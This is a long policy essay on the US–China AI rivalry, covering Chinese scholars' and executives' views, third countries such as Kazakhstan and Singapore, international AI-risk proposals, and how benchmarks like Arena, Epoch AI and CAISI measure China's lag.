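Cai divides American policy since 2017 into three stages. In Trump's first term, Washington mostly acted against particular companies and deals. It put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to those named on it, and AI was only one of several technologies it was concerned about. The Biden administration tried to identify what sets the upper limit on a country's AI and to control each step, from chip design and manufacturing equipment to memory and the training of models. It called this "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies, but Cai observes that the range of restricted technologies kept growing. In his second term, Trump has also tried to get the rest of the world to adopt the American technology stack, and has relied more on executive discretion and deal-making.

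This matches American officials' stated aims, including David Sacks's definition of winning. It also leads Cai to expect little to change under a new president. US government departments and companies disagree about how to compete with China and how much to sacrifice to do so, but she finds wide agreement that China is the main rival.

Guancha.cn began the interview by describing American alarm at Chinese models as close to panic, and asked whether more pressure might make Chinese AI stronger. Cai said that restrictions would first raise costs, then push companies towards Chinese substitutes, and might lead to a real advance only after a long time. She added that the gap with American AI could become permanent if companies duplicated work or settled for poor substitutes. But she thinks banning Chinese models could also backfire on Washington, by turning a contest in which China follows closed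 American models into one over whose open models the world uses.

She rules out cooperation on the subjects that matter most to each side's strength, including advanced chips, training data and the core capabilities of models. She thinks cooperation suits risks that cross borders and that no country can handle alone, provided neither side has to reveal its most sensitive technology. She suggests common methods for testing whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build or whether an AI agent departs from its instructions. The two countries could also notify each other of serious accidents and agree not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities. She thinks preventing military miscalculation is the most urgent task, even though she expects cooperation to exclude military technology itself.

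Guancha.cn also asked Cai about the claim by Gary Marcus, an American critic of the AI industry, that the United States cannot win the race and should cooperate. She agreed that no single contest would settle the matter. But she said cooperation could not replace competition, because chips, data and military uses of AI remain scarce and strategically important even when models spread easily.

### Scholars who talk openly about winning

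Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, wants China to compete much harder. In his September 2025 essay, published in English as *China's AI Strategy*, he compares American hopes for AGI to a Daoist's search for immortality, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving. He thinks American AI investment is a bubble that will burst by 2030.

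Di argues that free Chinese models are useful because they stop American companies from establishing a monopoly and bring other countries over to China's side. He likens this to "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of building strength in rural areas before taking the cities. He calls for subsidies, cheap finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to use Chinese AI in cars, homes, hospitals and even armies. He writes that China should approach this with a "land-grabbing" mentality and accept losses if necessary.

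Di believes that the contest will eventually depend on data and income from the more than six billion people who live outside both countries. This argument is more convincing for robots, cars and online services than for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers without sending any data back to China. He also attributes Chinese success with algorithms to an innate ethnic talent for mathematics, citing as evidence photographs of olympiad winners and AI research teams.

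Di reportedly talks often with officials from the foreign ministry and China's main economic planning agency, so his ideas may reach policymakers. His essay is not a government plan, but it shows how the openness that Xi presents as a gift to the world could also be a way to gain market share and influence. Rebecca Arcesati, who wrote the introduction to the English version, adds that Di seems less concerned that China may have its own AI bubble.

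Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng of Renmin University's Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies go further than Di about where China stands. In August 2026 they wrote in China Daily that the two countries had reached a stage of parallel technological progress. Their institute reposted the article with a Chinese headline putting the gap at only 2.7 percent, *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* (Shen and Dong, 2026). This is the Stanford figure for model performance that state media also use. To argue that China is also strong in computing power, they cite 26 major computing clusters in the United States and 22 in China. These numbers don't account for the size of the clusters, and Colin Kahl estimates that American companies are far ahead in total computing power.

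Their conclusion is much friendlier than the headline. They want the two countries to help poorer ones develop AI, build early-warning systems for AI risks together, and cooperate on medicine and climate change. They see parity as a reason for two leading powers to share responsibility, though an American who feared being overtaken could see it as a reason to develop AI faster.

### What developers say about their computing power

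Chinese experts haven't always seen chips as China's biggest problem in AI. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates a panel discussion from that spring among the government adviser Xue Lan, the investor Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Li called the shortage of computing power a relatively short-term problem, and the panel worried more about training talent and connecting universities with companies.

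By January 2026 developers had become less optimistic. At AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing on 10 January, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he explained that Chinese companies used most of their computing power to serve existing customers, while OpenAI and others could put huge resources into research on next-generation models. Speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20 percent, and one suggested that even this might be very optimistic.

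Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), said the gap might even be growing, because American companies had strong unreleased models. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese company could lead AI in three to five years, as had happened with electric vehicles, but that China would need better chips and more willingness to take risks in research. Yao and Huang Ping describe much the same weakness in original research, but Yao wants to fix it, while Huang thinks China can work around it.

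Tang sounded far more confident a few months later. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Chinese models had improved since January, so he may have changed his mind. He may also have spoken more freely among other researchers than in an exchange with a foreign competitor.

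In July, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, attributed this to surging demand and a shortage of computing power. Turning away paying customers is stronger evidence of a shortage than executives' statements. However, this was a shortage of computing power for running a finished model, which is a separate problem from the lack of chips for training new ones.

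Training became the main concern in November, when Washington began requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. People with knowledge of Moonshot told Reuters that if the company lost all its overseas computing power, it expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

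Reuters' sources also said that American defences against distillation had delayed Z.ai's next flagship model. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says that blocking distillation mostly slows the later stage of training, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. He says that losing overseas data centres hurts the first and largest stage, which gives a new flagship model its basic abilities.

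Executives can have reasons to complain about chips, since a shortage excuses delays and may help a company get government support. But Lau's and Wu's investors want to hear about growth, and Moonshot's suspended subscriptions are consistent with what the two executives said. Their complaints concern frontier models much more than everyday uses of AI. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, told AFP that the restrictions had hardly affected businesses that build AI into their products, because few of them train their own models. On this evidence, the American rule will slow Alibaba's and Moonshot's attempts to reach the frontier much more than it will slow diffusion.

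### What foreign readers see

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, posted an article in November titled "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour". It circulated widely in the industry, then disappeared. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, doesn't say who took it down or why. Censors may have thought it too gloomy, but Chen still gave AFP an interview under his own name, and Lau and Wu had made similar points to investors. People in China can evidently discuss the shortage in public, but foreign readers can't know how many other posts disappeared before anyone translated them.

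CISS says it does research for several ministries, including the foreign ministry, and Xue Lan advises China's cabinet. These ties make such scholars useful guides to what officials may be thinking, but also give them reasons to be careful. Huang's article suggests that scholars can disagree with the government about methods, such as how much to spend on basic research. None of the scholars discussed here criticises Xi or says that China should stop competing. Their published work doesn't show whether none of them holds such views or some do but prefer not to say so.

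The intended audience matters too. The CISS contributors, who want cooperation, published their collection in English for foreigners, while Di and Huang wrote in Chinese for Chinese readers. However, Cai argued for limited cooperation with the United States in an interview with a Chinese news site, which is a reason not to assume that only the Chinese texts are honest.

In the Chinese version of their article, Shen and Dong write that a country's ability to seize the opportunities of AI directly determines its place in future global competition. The English version in China Daily does not include this passage. Their institute describes the Chinese version as a translation of the English, so someone may have added the passage for Chinese readers, or the newspaper's editors may have cut it from an earlier draft.

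Foreign readers depend on a few translators for these views, as they do for Beijing's plans. Much of what they know about AGI-Next comes from ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, an English version of a transcript released by a Chinese influencer account. eWeek relied on reporting by the South China Morning Post, and the English version of Huang's article is a lightly edited machine translation. Each step can introduce mistakes, but the choice of what to translate probably matters more. A professor who quotes Mao and calls for land-grabbing is more likely to find an English publisher than one who discusses inconsistent data formats. The study of 140 military articles avoids this problem because the researchers included everything their search found, but nobody has yet done the same for what Chinese scholars have written about AI since ChatGPT.

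## How analysts outside the two countries see the rivalry

Most countries have few strong AI models of their own, so their banks, hospitals and ministries will depend on American or Chinese technology. Analysts in these countries generally accept that the United States and China dominate AI, but fewer accept that every other country must belong to an American or a Chinese camp.

The camps that do exist mix democracies and autocracies. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs. Its members include Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy. Two democracies, Indonesia and Brazil, helped found WAICO, China's AI cooperation organization. Southeast Asia has split between the two camps. *US-China AI race*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, lists Singapore and the Philippines in the American group and Indonesia,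 Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar in the Chinese one.

### European and Australian views of China's plans

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute, agrees with Kyle Chan that China is focusing on diffusion. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written shortly before China adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, she doubts that the state will spend its AI money well. Cash-strapped local governments have rushed to join the AI+ Initiative, many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and rigid state-owned companies may not know how to use the technology. Fast automation could also put people out of work.

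Arcesati reads the AI+ Initiative's penetration targets as signals to officials and companies. She would judge the five-year plan by output per worker in each industry rather than by the number of robots installed. This is a demanding test, and the figures that admirers of Chinese AI usually cite, such as downloads and robot installations, don't measure output per worker. Her article gives no productivity figures, so it doesn't show that the plan is failing. Her point is that the gains are still unproven.

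The United States Studies Centre in Australia is more optimistic, because China has a decent record with ten-year plans. Made in China 2025 helped make China a world leader in electric vehicles, advanced rail equipment and renewable power, though its results in aviation and chips were mixed. Of these industries, chips matter most for AI. The Centre also notes that Beijing has not explained how to measure "penetration" and has left regions to choose their own measures.

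These two assessments are compatible, since a plan can waste a lot of money and still build an industry. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*, an Indian commentary, makes this argument, attributing China's advantage to its willingness to fund costly experiments until a few succeed on a large scale. But if local governments are as short of cash as Arcesati says, they can't keep funding such experiments indefinitely.

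Arcesati, of MERICS, doesn't expect chip sales to keep China dependent on American suppliers, which was David Sacks's hope. She thinks self-reliance remains Beijing's main goal, and cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan (about 60 billion euros) in additional subsidies for chip companies. She expects Beijing to allow foreign chips for advanced work while Huawei catches up. Anthropic, which unlike MERICS competes with Chinese developers, reached a similar conclusion about self-reliance.

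### An Indian argument about markets beyond America

According to the Policy Circle commentary, the most important customers for Chinese AI are outside both countries. American companies usually sell access to models that stay on their own servers. Customers must pay in dollars, and the supplier can later change the price or withdraw the service. A ministry that handles tax records may prefer to run a model on its own machines, and a business in Kenya or Indonesia may want to adapt one to a local language. Chinese open-weight models allow both, at a price few domestic competitors can match. Export controls may even have helped by giving Chinese developers a reason to build models for the cheaper hardware that poorer customers own.

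Free models can also lead customers to Chinese cloud services and chips, much as Google profited from giving away Android. Chinese officials and executives have become prominent in UN discussions of technical standards, which American officials and laboratories often skip. If other countries adopt a standard that China drafted, Chinese products will already fit it.

This argument is a commercial version of Di Dongsheng's case for winning over the rest of the world, without the talk of land-grabbing. It explains the appeal of Chinese models well, but there is less evidence that they have won these markets. Downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in 2025, but a download doesn't show that a ministry uses the model for anything important. Customers also can't be sure of getting the next version, since Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access.

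Policy Circle's commentator also takes the political objections to Chinese models seriously. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and tests of DeepSeek found evasive or official answers about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Developers abroad can retrain a downloaded model to answer such questions, but they may miss subtler distortions it learned in training. The commentator therefore wants governments to test models independently for political bias, security, and performance in local languages, and wants buyers to distinguish between a model they run and inspect themselves and one they reach through a Chinese cloud, which could expose their data.

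None of this puts India on China's side. The Indian government has joined Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO, and the commentator hopes India will build models for countries with similar needs.

### Kazakhstan joins both groups

Kazakhstan has done more than any other country to test whether a government can belong to both the American and Chinese AI groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026 and the agreement founding WAICO in Shanghai three weeks later. Assel G. Bitabar explains the decision in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to improve the rest of the economy and become an export industry itself. Kazakhstan can't produce the technology it needs for this, so it buys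 from both powers.

Madiyev gave a further reason, quoted in The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026): countries now compete for the chance to help shape international AI rules, as well as for technology and talent. Kazakhstan has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and its regional office for Central Asia.

Kazakhstan has joined both groups, but it depends more on American technology than on Chinese technology. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first one started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Firebird, an American company, has agreed to develop a data centre complex with a planned investment of $10 billion. Madiyev says the complex will hold 100,000 processors. Kazakhstan's two main language models are built on weights published by Meta. According to Bitabar, China supplies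 parts of several layers of the technology.

Washington may not tolerate this arrangement. In August, Reuters saw an undated draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI cooperation, some of which are members of Pax Silica. The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* reports that, according to the draft, no member of Pax Silica could also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters couldn't establish when or in what form the letter would go out. When RUSI published Bitabar's article on 22 October, Kazakhstan was still in both groups, and no other country was.

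Aida Haidar, a journalist in Astana, suggests in *Experts: Kazakhstan's AI Balancing Could Challenge Old Logic of Geopolitical Rivalry* that AI might make it harder to sustain demands for loyalty, because trust and compatible systems could become as valuable as alliances. That may be true of software, but it's less convincing for chips, because American officials can delay shipments. Kazakhstan's best protection is probably its critical minerals. Washington wants new suppliers because China has used its near-monopolies as leverage in the trade war, so expelling Kazakhstan would also hurt the United States.

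### Does buying from one side mean joining it?

Countries can technically use both American and Chinese technology. Chan, an American analyst, told CNA that many already run Chinese open-source models on servers with Nvidia chips, and that many more would like to. Companies such as the German manufacturer Siemens also work with models from both countries. Chan worries about political pressure, since either power might demand that a country give up the other's technology in return for access to its own.

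How exposed a country would be to such a demand depends on what it buys. Nobody can remotely switch off a model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own machines, but a cloud provider can easily cut off a customer. Chips are somewhere in between, because they keep working after delivery but a growing industry always needs more. A cautious government might therefore accept a free model from either country but want more than one cloud supplier. If it wanted the best chips, it would have little choice but to stay on good terms with Washington.

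Singapore already does much of this. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but its national AI programme has built on Alibaba's Qwen. In September 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament that Singapore was considering an invitation to join WAICO (The Straits Times, *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*). She said Singapore's overall relationship with each partner was more meaningful than one-to-one comparisons of such initiatives. Lianhe Zaobao's *新加坡将考虑世界人工智能合作组织邀请* (2026) adds that she wanted technical standards to be interoperable, so that a product built to one standard would also work under another. Most companies in Singapore also do business abroad, and incompatible standards could force them to build everything twice.

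Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was less sure in November that Singapore could avoid choosing. He said that countries might have to pick one side's technology in some very advanced fields, but should be free to use either side's elsewhere, without exclusive arrangements. Head Topics' *PM Wong* reports that he also supported cooperating with Washington on its advanced chip controls. Singapore's non-alignment therefore includes helping the US enforce its restrictions on China.

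Australia has less freedom to choose because it is an American ally. The United States Studies Centre sees no way for it to avoid being "wedged" between the two powers. The centre recommends using technology from the United States or other trusted partners in Australia's telecommunications networks and data centres, and says the United States will expect Australia to keep Chinese products out of sensitive defence systems. It finds the choice less clear for electric cars, robots and language models such as DeepSeek, where cost also matters. It suggests working with China on uses of AI in climate and energy.

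In 2025 the Centre thought Australia might consider joining WAICO along with like-minded countries. Australia has since joined Pax Silica, and would have to leave it to join WAICO if Washington enforced the rule in its draft letter. The Centre also points out that poorer countries nearby will probably find Chinese hardware and free models cheapest. Australia and the United States will have to invest heavily in an alternative if they want those countries to buy it. Washington made a start in July 2026 with AI SPARK, a programme of funding and technical help for Southeast Asian governments that want to use American AI in public services.

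Japan is also in Pax Silica. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* cites Japan's Foreign Ministry on the joint statement that 35 governments signed in June. The statement covers research, computing infrastructure, energy and critical minerals, which all give governments practical reasons to work with Washington. A government could want this cooperation without believing in a worldwide contest of values. But the ministry's description of the statement is weak evidence of what Japanese analysts think.

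### What other countries want on AI risk

The clearest joint statement is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed on 21 September. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also proposed that UN members explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches dangerous levels of capability.

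The signatories include members of each group and countries in neither. Australia and Singapore belong to Pax Silica, Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and South Africa and Kenya also signed. Wong explained in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. The United States and China did not sign, nor did India, Japan, South Korea or Britain.

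The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* suggests that India preferred to keep its options open. Indian governments have long argued that AI rules must not lock in the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. The signatories of the call shared this concern and asked for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region. Many poorer countries will want that kind of help before they support strict rules because, as Policy Circle's commentator observes, Western safety warnings can sound like an attempt to preserve a hierarchy.

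Four days after the call, Washington and Beijing announced their own dialogue. The Tribune's commentator fears that the two governments could begin by discussing crises and end up writing rules for everyone. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) raises the more immediate problem that Southeast Asian countries will use American and Chinese systems in finance and critical infrastructure but are not included in the talks. Some also have little capacity to test advanced models. A hotline would not protect these countries if one of those systems failed. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a broader agreement between governments, technology companies and the international community, according to CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026).

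Other people give priority to talks between the two powers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged them to hold talks on AI before they agreed to the dialogue, according to the Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). The practical argument for this is strong, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all the most advanced models, and an international inspectorate that neither government accepted could inspect very few of them. Wong's hopes for Singapore also depend on the two countries avoiding conflict.

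Analysts outside the two countries disagree mostly about what should come after a two-power deal. The Jakarta Post's commentator calls the dialogue and hotline prudent first steps, and The Tribune's commentator thinks neither the bilateral talks nor the UN proposal would be enough alone. Emmie Hine, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs in 2025, doubted that the Trump administration would agree to substantive global talks on governing AI. The administration has since agreed to talks with Beijing but did not sign the wider call, so her doubt still looks reasonable.

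Smaller countries may have some bargaining power. The Tribune's commentator argues that the United States and China compete for customers too fiercely to collude for long, and that India should use this competition now to influence what counts as an "incident" before the two governments decide it between themselves. The columnist Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. India has a better chance of escaping this dependence than Laos does because its market is huge.

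Testing is the part of this agenda that smaller countries can begin without waiting for the United States or China. Several of them could fund a shared laboratory, which would help with the uneven expertise in Southeast Asia. They could examine Chinese open-weight models freely, but American developers would decide how much access to give them to closed models.

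## How far Chinese AI is behind American AI

The *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026 by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Less than three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. The two results are compatible because Stanford compared models by which answers people preferred, while CAISI tested which hard problems the models could solve.

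### What Stanford's 2.7 percent measures

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent of 1,464.

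The Elo formula converts a difference of *d* points into the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point gap means that if 100 people compared the two models, about 56 would choose Claude and 44 would choose Dola-Seed. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so we can't conclude from the ratings that the Chinese model has 97.3 percent of the American one's ability. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, people would still choose Claude about 56 percent of the time, but the gap between the ratings would become 8.4 percent.

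On Arena, China did most of its catching up before the spring of 2025. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000, so the American model should have won at least about 85 percent of comparisons. By February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was only 5 points behind, so each model should have won about half. In March 2026, the American lead was small, but nearly eight times as large as a year earlier.

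Newspapers in both countries mostly repeated the percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap had "largely closed". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it "the lowest on record". If that figure also came from Arena ratings, it was not the lowest, because R1 had been 0.4 percent behind.

Arena also can't measure abilities that voters don't notice. If two models write a good email, people may choose between them on tone, even if only one could find a security flaw in a large program. Singh and colleagues found in a 2025 study, cited by Stanford HAI, that training on extra data from Arena can raise a model's results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly show that a company has learned what Arena's voters like. American companies can do this too, so it's not clear that the problem favours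 China.

### Why estimates in months differ

Many analysts ask instead how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. The research institute Epoch AI answers this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking tasks. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer, tracks open-weight models on a fixed version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*

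| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best Chinese and best American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight and best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed frontier models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American frontier models, in five fields | about 8 months |
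| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro against the first closed model to score as high | 64 days at release |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because analysts calculate it differently. A Chinese model rarely gets the same score as an American one, so analysts have to choose how to measure the lag. The blogger scaling01 describes three ways to do this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in August. The Chinese model is seven months behind the first American model and one month behind the second. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag four months.

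The blogger prefers the line. Raschka counts from the first closed model with an equal or higher score, so his lags are short. He also measures them on the day of release, when a lag is at its shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because time had passed and Moonshot had released nothing better.

Epoch's four-month figure compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones. Because it isn't limited to Chinese models, and some Chinese models are closed, it doesn't measure China's lag directly. But the best open-weight models of 2026 included GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese, so the figure suggests that China's lag this year has been shorter than its seven-month average since 2023.

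Epoch AI also put the open models an average of 8 index points behind. By Epoch's estimate, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The lag can still be four months because progress comes in jumps. If an American company releases a model 8 points better than any before it, a Chinese model that matched the old leader only a day earlier is now 8 points behind.

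Composite scores from Artificial Analysis are harder to interpret because the company has changed its method. In September 2026 it gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, while Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics maker, cited 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Two months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap appears to have grown from about 12 points to 18, but the two pairs of scores may not be comparable.

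On the fixed index that Raschka uses, Claude scored 368 and Kimi scored 337, which is 8 percent lower. The gap between the same two models was 28 percent on the newer index, probably because that index contains harder tests. Analysts can therefore make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing which index to cite.

In late November, Ahmed reported estimates that Chinese AI was three to nine months behind American AI. Epoch's estimate, near the middle of that range, has the best support for general ability because Epoch uses a broad set of tests and applies one method to both countries. The gap varies widely between kinds of task, which a single number doesn't show.

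### What government testers found

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that infers a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. The results go on a scale like Arena's. CAISI explains in a later evaluation that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800, according to an article on the Russian site Takoe Kino (2026).

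A difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving, DeepSeek would succeed about 7 percent of the time. This is a much bigger difference than the 56 to 44 split on Arena.

The gap varied widely by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a test of fixing bugs in real software, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On one set of hacking challenges, the scores were about 32 and 71 percent. DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is therefore much easier to defend on science questions than on hacking.

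Critics objected that two of CAISI's nine tests are private and that DeepSeek did worst on those two. Outsiders can't reproduce these results, so they have to trust the US government. But developers can't train on questions they have never seen, which makes private tests a better check on whether a model can handle new problems. An independent organisation could settle the matter by running its own private tests.

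The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening while Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, where officials have used its work politically. When it tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results made clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, which houses CAISI. But CAISI's own conclusions have been more measured. In November 2025 it wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed growing depth in the Chinese industry, and in July 2026 it said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier.

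UK AISI, which has no obvious reason to favour American companies, tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model. The testers first asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code on the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none.

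The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

This is good evidence that K3 was well behind at hacking, but UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. Their overall cyber score for K3 is based only on the 41 browser flaws, and they tested the American models with safeguards switched off. Switching off safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do, but ordinary customers can't get those versions, so the difference between the products on sale may be smaller. The simulated network also had nobody defending it.

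### How people read DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

R1 and K3 each persuaded many Americans that China had nearly caught up. After R1 came out in January 2025, major US technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars, according to Stanford HAI. Investors worried that cheaper training would hurt American companies, which could have happened even if American models remained better. American politicians mostly discussed R1 as a matter of national rivalry, and Dario Amodei used it to argue for tighter chip controls.

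How far behind R1 was depended on the measure. It was almost level on Arena, but Raschka puts it 130 days behind, with performance that a closed model had reached in September 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, so R1 was an impressive and cheap version of a kind of model that already existed.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), from the American outlet Axios, reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag (quoted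 in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

People also used K3 to support arguments they were already making. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, thought investors might have to rethink their assumptions if businesses switched to free Chinese models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called K3 a genuinely capable model, even though OpenAI accuses people linked to Moonshot of copying.

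In mid-July, China had erased the American lead in front-end coding, but in little else. The Chinese model K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Samm Sacks, now at Johns Hopkins University, told the newspaper that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Raschka's method puts K3 at 95 days behind American AI when it was released.

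Chinese accounts put more weight on the number of companies doing well. China Daily wrote that a wider group of developers was increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances. Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have all released models close to the frontier, which is stronger evidence of progress than one model's ranking. Cai Cuihong was less confident, warning in August that the gap could still become permanent.

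In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, tries to explain why Americans keep expecting China to win. She writes that many are still living in the "DeepSeek shock", accepting that China is behind on tests but suspecting it has some advantage that the tests miss. She thinks commentators mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole industry. This explains the reaction to K3 well, though fear of another surprise isn't irrational, since DeepSeek's R1 surprised most people.

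### Chips, money, people and power

China trails the United States by much more in private AI investment than in the number of notable models it produces. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1, according to Stanford figures reported by crypto.news. The same figures list 50 notable models from American developers that year and 30 from Chinese developers, a ratio of less than 2 to 1.

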